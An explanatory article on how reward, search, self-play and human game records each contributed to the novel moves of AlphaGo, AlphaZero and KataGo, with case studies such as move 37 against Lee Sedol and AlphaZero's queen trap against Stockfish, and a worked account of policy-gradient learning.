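# Novel strategies from self-play in Go and chess: what reward, search and self-play each contributed

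## The programs and the question they raise

AlphaGo and AlphaZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, an artificial-intelligence laboratory in London owned by Google. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone and beat a champion program in each. Both programs also found moves, openings and plans that expert players had not used or had dismissed.

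DeepMind's engineers built programs that learn, and they measured success by winning. They did not write these moves into the programs. When such a program plays a move no expert would play, what produced the move?

The novel strategies could have come from the training signal (a number for winning or losing), the lookahead before each move, the millions of games the program played against itself, the human games that some versions studied, or the engineers' design. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) examines the most famous case, move 37 of the second game against Lee. The part of AlphaGo that imitated human players gave the move a very low probability, so Bailey reasoned that its high value must have come from the games AlphaGo played against itself. Even with that high value, the lookahead might never have tried it. If Bailey is right, no single part of the program fully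 explains the move.

### Enough Go and chess to follow the examples

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty intersection next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White, who moves second, gets compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. The half point rules out ties. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, which affects how a program plays if it trains only on wins and losses.

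Go players count lines from the edge of the board, so the 3-3 point lies on the third line from both sides of a corner. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner, worked out over generations. A ladder is a capturing sequence in which one side threatens the same group move after move, sometimes across the whole board.

The aim of chess is to checkmate the opponent's king, and many games between strong players end in a draw. Players measure material in pawns. A knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook about five and a queen about nine. In a sacrifice, a player deliberately gives up material for something else, such as an attack or more active pieces.

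Chess and Go both have too many possible games for a program to search them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that chess has roughly 35 legal moves per turn and lasts about 80 turns, while Go has roughly 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150. A program therefore has to ignore most moves and stop searching long before the end of the game, and AlphaGo has one part for each of these tasks.

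### One position, part by part

In October 2015 an early AlphaGo played ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion. The AlphaGo paper shows one position from an informal game, with Black (AlphaGo) to move, and prints the output of each part of the program.

The *policy* is a neural network, a very large adjustable formula, that takes the board as input and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. On positions held back from training, it ranked the human player's move first 57% of the time. A move's *prior* is the probability the policy gives it before any lookahead. In the Fan Hui position, a move's prior is roughly the chance that a strong human would have played it.

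The *value function* is a second network that takes a position and outputs a single number, an estimate of the final result. For the Fan Hui position, the paper shows this estimate as a winning percentage for each position Black could reach in one move.

AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest prior or the best estimate. A *tree search* looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Each pass, called a *simulation*, started from the position on the board and followed moves that had a high prior or had turned out well so far, with some allowance for moves seldom tried. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's evaluation of the position with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game by a cruder policy, then carried the average back along the path. When time ran out, it played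 the move that the most simulations had passed through. The most-visited path also included a predicted reply for White. Fan Hui played a different move, but in his commentary afterwards he preferred the predicted one.

A program can skip the search and play the move its policy rates highest. This version of the program, called the *raw network*, is useful for experiments because it shows what the network itself learned in training.

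The *reward* is the number given at the end of a game: +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and, in chess, 0 for a draw. AlphaGo received no reward when it played Black's move against Fan Hui. Reward had already shaped its networks during training. The search still used the rule for scoring a finished game to decide who had won each quick playout.

In *self-play*, the program generates its training games by playing both sides or by playing an earlier version of itself. Suppose the Fan Hui position had come up in self-play and Black had gone on to win. Training would then have moved the value network's estimate for that position towards a Black win. A *policy gradient*, a rule that makes the moves played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, would have raised the probability of all Black's moves in that game, including the poor ones. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui had a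 second policy trained by policy gradient. The value network was trained on that policy's self-play games, but the search still took its priors from the policy trained on human moves.

### Five programs

The programs combine these parts differently. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, uses the name AlphaGo Lee for the version that played in Seoul and AlphaGo Master for the one that beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. David Wu first described KataGo, his open-source program, in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

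| Program | Year | Game | Human games in training? | Search in training? | Search in play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | Go | Yes | In part: to generate games for the value network | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | Go | Yes, as a starting point | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Go, chess, shogi | No | Yes | Yes |
| KataGo | 2019 | Go | No; some outside positions in later networks | Yes | Yes |

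As the last column shows, every program here used search in its matches, so neither the results nor the famous moves from those matches can show how much the search contributed. Measuring that requires experiments with the search switched off.

The column on human games is more informative. Master and Zero share a learning algorithm, a search algorithm and a network architecture. Master started from human games and kept some handcrafted inputs and the quick playouts, while Zero started from random play and used none of these. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, Master at 4,858 and Zero at 5,185 on the *Elo* scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. Zero then won a match against Master by 89 games to 11, so human games were clearly not necessary for this level of strength.

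AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to three games, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that the chess network cannot play Go well. The method of learning carried over from game to game, along with everything the engineers had built into it.

The "no" for KataGo needs a qualification. Wu started his main run from random play with no outside data. Some later networks began part of their self-play, between 5% and 10% according to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, from positions in human and other outside games. The program still generated all the games itself. The project's KataGo overview describes such data as unnecessary for top strength and mildly helpful against some opponents. The public training run was still adding networks in April 2026.

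### Two claims about reward

The selection claim is that reward only chooses among behaviours that something else has generated. Herbert Roitblat wrote in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that "Rewards select among available alternatives but they cannot create those alternatives." He compares this to evolution, in which selection acts on variation produced by mutation and recombination, so a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly like a bat. Roitblat argues that AlphaZero's designers supplied the raw material by giving the program the rules, a network that outputs a list of move probabilities, a tree whose branches are the legal moves, a procedure for searching that tree, and itself as an opponent. The program could choose only legal moves, so it could not, for example, have stacked the stones in a pile. On this view, a startling move was on the list of legal moves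 from the beginning, and reward only made it more likely.

The creation claim is that training on reward can itself produce behaviours that did not exist before. Its main source, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence. Its main example is Go, where earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero had one objective, a reward that stays at zero until the game is over, and its play came to include new opening sequences, surprising shapes and a habit of playing safe when ahead. The proposal assumes an agent able to learn and an environment to learn in, as well as a reward. A defender can accept that every move was already legal and still hold that a forty-move plan did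 not exist until training put it together. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, credited AlphaZero with "the essence of creativity" in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sets a higher standard for invention. He says in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo found new strategies, but that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go.

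### Three senses of "new"

Both claims depend on whether a behaviour existed beforehand. People check this in three ways, and they don't always notice which one they are using.

A move can be new in the sense that it is absent from the human games and teaching recorded up to some date. The comparison has to be between kinds of move, such as a corner sequence or a plan, and someone who knows the game has to judge what counts as the same kind. Comparing exact whole-board positions would not work, because Go offers about 250 choices a turn and most games reach an unrecorded position fairly early. Every move after that would count as new, including a beginner's blunder.

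A move can also be new because it is absent from the program's training data. That data is fixed when a program learns from human games, but it grows during self-play, and a new sequence enters it soon after the program first plays it. Novelty in this sense is therefore best judged against the data from before that first play.

A move can also be improbable under the program's own policy. The network outputs this probability directly, and it varies between networks and over the course of training.

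A strategy can be missing from a program's training data and still be familiar to human players. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) examines the 12 most popular human chess openings, each played more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, yet it found all 12 and played them often during training. If "new" means missing from the training data until the program played it, then self-play produced much that was new, even though any club player would recognise it.

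AlphaGo Zero's corner play shows the reverse. The program first rediscovered joseki that professionals use, and later came to favour variations that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown. Although these variations were missing from the human record, they are unlikely to have had low probability under AlphaGo Zero's policy by the time it played them regularly, because training makes the policy match the moves that the search selects.

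A human can still find a move that humans are very unlikely to play. After the Seoul match, Google gave AlphaGo's famous move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. It gave the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played and which won him that game. The figure most likely comes from the policy trained on human moves. It is also less extreme than it sounds. If each of the 29.4 million human positions used to train that policy had offered one move with that chance, human players would have chosen such a move about 2,900 times.

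KataGo's developers have made use of the gap in training. Some of the outside positions they add are "hint" positions, each with a possible good move that the network may rate as unlikely, and the training code makes the search examine that move in depth. When a hint comes from a human game, people have already played the move, but the network's policy may still assign it almost no probability.

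## Moves and plans that surprised experts

### Move 37

In the second game in Seoul, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played Black against Lee Sedol. Lee had a stone on the fourth line near the middle of the right side. On move 37 AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's and closer to the centre.

Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the enemy stone towards the edge of the board. White usually extends along the side, Black extends in parallel, and White gets a strip of territory while Black gets a wall facing the centre. The target is normally on the third line, so the strip is two points deep. Against a fourth-line stone the strip is three points deep, and teachers held that this was too much territory to give up for a wall whose value nobody could yet count. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* describes the move as seeming to grant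 territory instead of limiting it.

Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank (9-dan) who was commenting on the game in English, placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he thought someone had entered the move wrongly. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a player passed on a report that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move, possibly this one, and rated it as the work of a middling professional. That report is second-hand, but the general disbelief is well documented. Lee took more than 12 minutes to play his next move.

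Lee lost the game by resignation. In a later documentary about the match, he said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculates probabilities, but move 37 changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" (quoted in Dean, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, 2026). At the press conference straight after the game, he said that he was speechless and had never felt ahead, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). If so, move 37 did not take a winning game away from him.

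Go Magic says the move connected distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups and prepared later attacks. Hassabis goes further and calls it decisive, because a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Both accounts rely on hindsight. A stone near the middle of one side will have some effect on most of the fighting that follows, so it is easy to credit the stone when its owner wins.

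KataGo allows a better check, because it is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016 and anyone can run it on the position. Its analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) supports the move, making one other exchange first and then playing the same shoulder hit. A recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25%, compared with the famous 1 in 10,000, which Dean confirms came from the policy that AlphaGo learned from human games.

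Wu reports that KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about as good. So AlphaGo found a good move that professionals of the day would have rejected, but the move did not decide the game.

KataGo can be wrong too. In the summer of 2026 the Korean champion Shin Jinseo beat it by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz, in *go lives*, describes as roughly one extra move at the start. But Wu's account of where such programs fail suggests that they can be trusted on move 37. They are weakest in long, sharp fights, where a player has to work out one exact sequence, and strongest in quiet positions with many plausible moves, where a player has to judge which result will be worth more fifty moves later. Move 37 was a choice of the second kind, since the follow-ups were easy to see and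 professionals simply thought they were bad for Black.

Similar moves had been played before. Robert Jasiek, another player in the forum thread, pointed the same day to Takemiya Masaki, a professional famous for building in the centre, who had played on the 5-5 point against an enemy stone on the 4-4 point. That is also a fifth-line shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone, but in a corner. Fairbairn (2017), in *A further AlphaGo/Go Seigen parallel*, found an unusual shoulder hit at move 51 of a 1935 game, which the player who made it lost by a point and a half. The game was played in the aftermath of shinfuseki, the "new opening" style that Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen launched in autumn 1933. Rapley (2025), in *Shinfuseki*, describes the style's reputation as a modernist revolution that put speed, scale and the centre of the board ahead of slower, piecemeal play.

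In these games, a few strong human players gave up territory at the side for influence in the centre, though none of the games contains move 37 itself. Most of their successors had stopped making that trade. AlphaGo's contribution was to evaluate the trade as good in this position.

In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) still holds that AlphaGo was creative, arguing that Go has so many possible positions that the program "has to be creative, not just calculative." This argument is weaker than his testimony, because the game is also too large for weak Go programs to calculate everything.

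Calling a surprising move creative can also be misleading. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo played another move that looked wrong. Hassabis posted during the game that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake by missing a tactic that human players know. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) later suggested that the move might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won the game after 280 moves. By then people were giving its strange moves the benefit of the doubt, but the win did not show whether this one was good.

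### AlphaGo's new openings

A single move in one game is weak evidence of a new way of playing, but AlphaGo's games against itself contained more surprising moves. Fan Hui, who had lost to the program in 2015, wrote commentaries on some of these games with two 9-dan players, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assures readers that White's move 20 in one game is not a misprint. He also says that one of Black's opening blocks would strike professionals as soft. Gu and Zhou told him that an early exchange in the corner was unusual but lost nothing.

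AlphaGo Master then won all sixty of its online games, playing through an account that nobody could identify at first. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in all three games of a formal match. Ke said that AlphaGo had played much like a human a year earlier but now played "like the God of Go" (Fortune, 2017).

Master's best-known habit was the early 3-3 invasion. A player who opens a corner on the 4-4 point leaves the 3-3 point open. An opponent who plays there can usually secure the corner, but the first player gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers told students to wait until other stones had made that wall less useful. Master invaded while most of the board was still empty. It also tended to leave out two second-line moves from the traditional sequence, because they help the opponent strengthen the wall.

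Professionals now play the early invasion routinely and no longer follow the old warning against it. DeepMind later released a teaching tool that gives AlphaGo's estimated winning chances for opening moves. At move 7 of one of the Master games, Black's fourth move, the tool rates a 3-3 invasion just 0.1 percentage points above the quieter move Black actually played, a second stone to guard his own corner. By AlphaGo's evaluation, the discouraged invasion was acceptable and sometimes the best move by a small margin, but the alternatives were not bad.

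Master's preference for guarding corners stands out more clearly when compared with human games. Fairbairn describes a position, analysed by the professional Ohashi Hirofumi, in which Master is about to play the sixth move as White. Fairbairn's database held 354 earlier games with the same position. In 160 of them, White split the right side by placing a stone between Black's two corners, which Ohashi says players regarded as common sense. In 87% of the games, White played somewhere on that side. Master instead guarded its own corner, a move no professional in the database had made in that position. It did so four times in the sixty games.

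DeepMind's tool gives the same choice a higher rating. In a similar Master opening, it rates a split 2.1 points below guarding the corner, a much larger gap than for the 3-3 invasion. However, the tool's ratings come from a later AlphaGo, so the agreement is between two versions of the same program.

Even this may have a human forerunner. Ohashi says that Go Seigen, one of the founders of the 1930s style, had insisted that the split was bad. Bill Spight, replying to Fairbairn, was less sure. Go Seigen's ten-volume work on the opening recommends such a split only sometimes, and people in his study group remembered him changing his mind from week to week. He wrote so much that someone looking for precedents can find one for almost anything.

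A third pattern in AlphaGo's play led to the most careful argument about novelty. When an opponent had guarded a 4-4 corner with a second stone, AlphaGo often placed a stone directly against that second stone. Chang Hao, a former world champion, had learned this attachment as a move for handicap games or for getting out of trouble. In *alphago self-analysis by fan hui* (started by dhu163, 2017), a forum thread on the self-play games, John Fairbairn objected that the move was old. He counted more than 1,000 database games with it and traced it to Hashimoto Utaro in the 1930s.

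Another player, posting as Uberdude, replied that most humans used the attachment when an enemy stone was already pressing them from the side. AlphaGo played it in quiet corners with nothing else nearby. He searched for that situation and got these counts:

| Games searched | Times the situation arose | Attachments played |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly professional human games | 13,790 | 57 |
| Hashimoto Utaro's own games | 22 | 2 |
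| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master | 7 | 5 |

Both men were right, but they were answering different questions. A few masters had already played the move, even in quiet corners, but it was new as a default choice, since human players ranked it fourteenth. The AlphaGo sample is tiny, and the openings in those twenty games are similar, but the gap between 0.4% and five in seven is hard to attribute to chance.

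It is less certain that the attachment is better than the human favourite, a slide towards the corner. A player in the same thread had watched many four-stone handicap games by FineArt, a strong Chinese program, and saw it play the slide almost every time. Handicap games call for different tactics, so this doesn't show that AlphaGo's choice was wrong, but it is a reason not to treat every move that one program plays regularly as a discovery about Go.

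These openings gave Master an advantage. Wu says that in many of the sixty games the human was already far behind, by an engine's standards, when the opening ended. He doubts that human players gain much from copying these openings, because the lead in their games later swings by far more than an opening advantage is worth.

Professionals have copied these moves anyway. Lee told an audience in Seoul that AI had changed the basic concepts of Go (Kim, 2026, *이세돌, 10년 만에 허사비스와 재회…"알파고 이후 바둑의 세계 바뀌었다*). At another anniversary event, he said he could no longer bring himself to doubt an AI's moves (Kim, 2026, *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어*). This deference affects how much weight expert approval deserves. In 2016, professionals judged AlphaGo's moves by standards they had learned from other people. Today's professionals have trained with engines for years, so when they call one of those moves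 natural, they are partly repeating what they learned from engines.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Chess experts already had engines far stronger than any human, so to surprise them AlphaZero had to find moves that those engines would not have suggested. Its main opponent was Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the leading computer chess championship in 2016.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues announced the first match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in December 2017. The two programs played 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with White, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million.

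Critics quickly raised objections to the match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, pointed out that DeepMind had used a year-old version. Stockfish normally saves time on easy moves to use on hard ones, but it couldn't do so with a fixed minute per move. DeepMind gave it 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, which Romstad considered far too little. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. Others noted that Stockfish had no library of opening moves, that AlphaZero ran on specialised Google chips, and that DeepMind had released only ten of the games.

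DeepMind answered most of this in the version of the paper that *Science* published in December 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory, as in the 2016 championship. AlphaZero also won matches that began from set opening positions, a match against a newer development version of Stockfish, and one against Stockfish with an opening library.

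Romstad had been right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's scores correspond to an Elo lead of about 100 points in the first match and about 50 in the second. The original conditions had therefore exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but it was still clearly the stronger program after DeepMind changed them. The hardware dispute cannot be settled cleanly, because the two programs do different kinds of arithmetic and there is no agreed way to compare the chips.

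### A queen shut in the corner

The results show that AlphaZero was stronger, but grandmasters talked about the style of its wins. Peter Heine Nielsen, a Danish grandmaster, said he had always wondered what it would be like if a superior species landed on earth and showed people how it played chess, and now he knew.

One of the ten games from the first match shows what he meant. AlphaZero had White. On its sixth move it pushed a pawn into the centre and let Stockfish win it. In return White's pieces came out quickly, while one black knight kept having to move. By move 22 a white rook stood on f6, deep in Black's half, where a white pawn protected it and no black pawn could drive it away. (Chess players name squares by a letter for the column, a to h from White's left, and a number for the row, counted from White's side.)

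AlphaZero advanced the pawn on the far right of the board rather than rushing to attack the king, moving it to h4 on move 31, h5 on move 36 and h6 on move 42. Chess players call a pawn on either edge a rook's pawn because a rook starts behind it. Beginners learn not to push the rook's pawn in front of their own king without a reason, since doing so weakens the king's shelter. On h6, the pawn stood beside Black's king and guarded g7, so the king could not escape through that square.

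On move 44 AlphaZero let Stockfish's queen capture another pawn in the centre. AlphaZero then attacked the queen with a rook, and the queen went back to h8, the corner behind Black's own king. Two moves after that attack, AlphaZero gave up the rook for a knight. On move 49 it trapped the queen by putting its other rook on f6. Black's king and pawn blocked the queen on two sides, and on the diagonal it could move only to squares where White would capture it.

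Stockfish, playing Black, was now about four pawns ahead in the usual count of material. A queen is worth nine pawns in that count even in the corner, where Stockfish's queen was contributing nothing. Stockfish moved its rooks back and forth and used up its spare pawn moves, then gave up the queen for a rook on move 56 and lost four moves later.

Silver described a similar game to MIT Technology Review. AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth, while Stockfish's evaluation showed Stockfish winning comfortably. He said that people had written Stockfish's rules for judging a position, so the program had trouble with positions where those rules fail. The trapped queen fits that explanation well. But Silver helped create AlphaZero, and a win over an opponent that misjudged the position does not prove that each sacrifice was the best move available.

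Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, two English chess players who studied AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019), found that the program repeatedly advanced its rook's pawn, gave up material for time and space, and left enemy pieces with nowhere useful to go. The advanced pawn often becomes useful only much later, perhaps after thirty moves, when the defending king has no escape square or an endgame leaves the pawn two steps from becoming a queen.

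Human players had used each of these ideas before AlphaZero. Tigran Petrosian, later world champion, offered a rook for a bishop against Samuel Reshevsky in Zurich in 1953 to set up a lasting blockade. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for pushing his rook's pawns in the 1960s. Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, wrote in a *Science* editorial published beside the 2018 paper that he was pleased to see AlphaZero play a dynamic style much like his own. But no human came close to AlphaZero in how often it made such long-term investments, or in how rarely they failed against an opponent that punished almost every human who tried them.

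AlphaZero's openings were more conventional still. It had found the twelve most popular human openings during training, and in the match with Stockfish it mostly stayed with lines that grandmasters respect. Even the pawn sacrifice on move six of the trapped-queen game was established theory, and grandmasters had been playing it for about ten years. The first dozen moves would not have surprised a specialist, and the unfamiliar play began after opening theory ran out.

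Stockfish's developers have since adopted a neural network to judge positions, as AlphaZero does. They added it in 2020 and had removed the handwritten evaluation rules by 2024. The result is far stronger than the Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero. But they trained later versions partly on positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's published method, so a modern Stockfish's favorable evaluation of an AlphaZero sacrifice is not fully independent evidence that the move was good.

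## What a win or a loss changes in the networks

### Copying human moves

AlphaGo's training began without any reward. DeepMind first trained a policy to imitate the strong amateurs on the internet Go server. After each batch of recorded positions, the training program adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by this rule:

Δw ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂w

Here, s is the position, a is the move the human played, and p(a|s) is the probability the network gave that move. Δw is the change in the weights, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The derivative gives the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the logarithm of the probability fastest. Because of the logarithm, doubling a probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling it from 40% to 80%.

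This rule doesn't use the result of the game. A loser's move counts as much as a winner's, so the network learns the moves people play, whether or not they work. Only the choice of which people to copy steers it toward better moves. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a forerunner of AlphaGo's policy and gave it each player's rank as an extra input. The network won 68% of its games against a fixed opponent when that input was set to 9-dan, the highest rank, and 49% when it was set to 1-dan.

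### Reinforcing the program's own moves

DeepMind then copied the finished imitation network and trained the copy by policy gradient. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from a growing pool, so that it would not just learn to beat its latest version. After each game, the training program went back over the copy's moves and applied this rule to each one:

Δw ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂w

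This rule differs from the imitation rule only in that a is now the program's own move and the new term z is the reward. After a win, the update makes the policy more likely to repeat the moves it played, and after a loss, less likely. Silver and colleagues ran this for 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, which took one day on 50 graphics processors. Imitation training had taken three weeks on the same number of processors.

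A single game's result is a very noisy measure of how good any one move was. Suppose a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Its average reward is 0.04 higher, but each game still returns +1 or -1. The policy would have to play the move about 600 times before the typical random error in its average reward fell to 0.04. Training still works because good moves appear in slightly more wins than losses, and the random errors average out over many games.

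DeepMind reduced the noise on a second pass by replacing z with z - v(s), where v(s) is the value network's estimate for the position. A win from a position rated at 0.9 then counts for 0.1, while a win from a position rated at -0.6 counts for 1.6. Silver and colleagues report a small improvement.

To measure the gain from reward, DeepMind tested the policy without search. One opponent was Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move and was ranked 2-dan amateur. The reward-trained policy won 85% of its games against Pachi. Silver and colleagues compared this with 11% for the best earlier network trained only on human moves.

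The 11% figure belongs to the 2014 network. AlphaGo's own imitation policy was much stronger, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison.

| Network, playing without search | Trained on | Opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues' network | Human moves | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 11% |
| AlphaGo's imitation policy | Human moves | Pachi, 400,000 simulations | 55% |
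| AlphaGo's reward-trained policy | Human moves, then self-play | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 85% |
| AlphaGo's reward-trained policy | Human moves, then self-play | AlphaGo's imitation policy | Over 80% |

The last row is the fairest measure, because the two networks have the same design and started the self-play stage with the same weights. A score of 80% corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, while going from 11% to 85% against the same opponent would correspond to a gain of about 660. Reward made the policy clearly stronger, but much of the apparent gain from 11% to 85% came from better imitation.

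Some of the 240 points may also have come from the policy concentrating its probability on moves it already favored. In these tests DeepMind drew the reward-trained policy's moves at random according to its probabilities. If a policy already gives the best move 60%, raising that to 90% makes it stronger without changing how it ranks the moves. Silver and colleagues found that the weaker imitation policy guided AlphaGo's search better than the reward-trained one. They suspected a similar cause, that humans choose a varied set of promising moves while reward training concentrates on the single best one.

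### A move the policy almost never plays

The policy-gradient rule assigns credit or blame only to moves that the policy played. The probabilities of other moves can still change a little, because all the probabilities in a position must add up to 1. After a loss, the alternatives to each move the policy played become slightly more likely, whether or not they are good.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact size of the average effect for a simple kind of policy, a lookup table with a separate adjustable score for every move in every position. Apart from a constant, the gradient for one score is a product of three numbers:

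(how often the position arises) × (the probability of the move) × (the advantage of the move)

The *advantage*, written A, is the average result after a move minus the average result of the policy's usual play from that position. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets very little credit even if it is excellent, because the policy rarely plays it.

A variant called the natural policy gradient cancels the first two factors. For a lookup table it reduces to a short formula:

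p′ ∝ p × exp(ηA)

To get the new probability p′, the program multiplies the old one by an exponential, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. η sets the step size. Agarwal and colleagues prove this rule for problems in which later rewards count for less. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same rule for problems like Go, where a win after 300 moves is worth as much as a win after 100. AlphaGo used the ordinary gradient, which raises the probability of a rare good move less than this formula does.

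The imitation policy gave move 37 a probability p of 0.0001. If a move starts at that probability and has an advantage of 1, every other move has an advantage of 0, and η is 1, then each full update multiplies the move's odds by e, about 2.72.

| Full updates | Probability of the move | Average visits to the position per play of the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 6 | 3.9% | 26 |
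| 9 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 69% | 1.5 |

Ten updates raise the move's probability from 1 in 10,000 to more than one half. But a full update requires the advantage of every move, and a program that learns only from its own games has to play a move to find out its advantage. At the start, it plays this move once in 10,000 visits. If each play produced one full update and nothing else changed, the ten updates would take about 16,000 visits, roughly 10,000 of them before the first play.

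An advantage of 1 is also unrealistically large, since it could mean that the move turns an even game into a certain win. In the Master opening, DeepMind's teaching tool gave guarding the corner a win probability 2.1 percentage points higher than splitting the side, a difference of 0.042 in average reward. With an advantage that small, the same climb takes about 220 full updates.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the lookup-table rule is equivalent to a standard version of replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. In that model, each type's share of a population grows or shrinks according to how its success compares with the average, and no new types appear. Herbert Roitblat's comparison between reward and natural selection is therefore mathematically correct for this rule, though without mutation. The ordinary gradient matches the model less closely. *Demonstrating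 Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a similar equation in which a variant's rarity also slows changes to its score.

A policy network never gives a legal move a probability of exactly 0. Its last step, a softmax, takes the exponential of each move's score and divides by the total, and exponentials are always positive. If p were 0, reward could not raise it, however good the move, because the formula multiplies by p. Since every legal move in Go starts with a positive probability, a rare move is held back only by the wait for the policy to play it.

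Researchers who use reward to train language models have found the same distinction. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes correct answers so improbable that a limited number of attempts practically never produces them. Training can make such answers likely enough to appear, although they were technically possible all along. *MInTRL* (2026) concludes that, with a limited number of attempts, training behaves as if only the answers that show up could earn a reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that the number of attempts training needs depends on how likely the starting model was to answer correctly.

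### A good sacrifice can lose probability

A move's advantage also depends on how well the policy plays afterwards. For example, a sacrifice might always win with the right follow-up and always lose without it. If the policy plays the follow-up 10% of the time, the average result of the sacrifice is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (-1), or -0.8. If the policy's average result from that position is 0, training on the reward makes the policy play the sacrifice less often, even though it is the winning move.

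The follow-up becomes more probable each time the policy plays it and wins. Once the policy plays it more than half the time after the sacrifice, the average result of the sacrifice rises above 0, and the sacrifice becomes more probable too. But the policy can learn the follow-up only from games in which it makes the sacrifice, and it is making the sacrifice less and less often. It may stop making the sacrifice before it has learned the follow-up.

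Agarwal and colleagues analyse an extreme version of this problem, in which a program gets a reward only after choosing the right action at every step of a long chain. For policies that give the right action less than a one-in-four chance each time, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. The problem is less severe in Go, because every finished game produces a win or a loss and a program that plays its earlier versions will see plenty of both. Still, a plan that succeeds only after many accurate moves is hard to learn by policy gradient alone. Search helps because it can find the follow-up before the policy plays it reliably.

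### What changes when one network serves every position

A lookup table could never have learned Go in this way. Maddison and colleagues put the number of possible positions at about 10^170, and the policy-gradient stage lasted 1.28 million games. Apart from the opening moves, nearly every position in those games occurred only once, so the 10,000 visits in the worked example would never have happened.

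AlphaGo's policy network used the same weights for every position. Silver and colleagues give layer sizes that imply about 3.9 million weights. Most of these were in small filters that responded to patterns of stones, and the network applied each filter at every point on the board. When a win changed a filter, the network's output changed wherever that filter's pattern appeared, including in positions new to the program.

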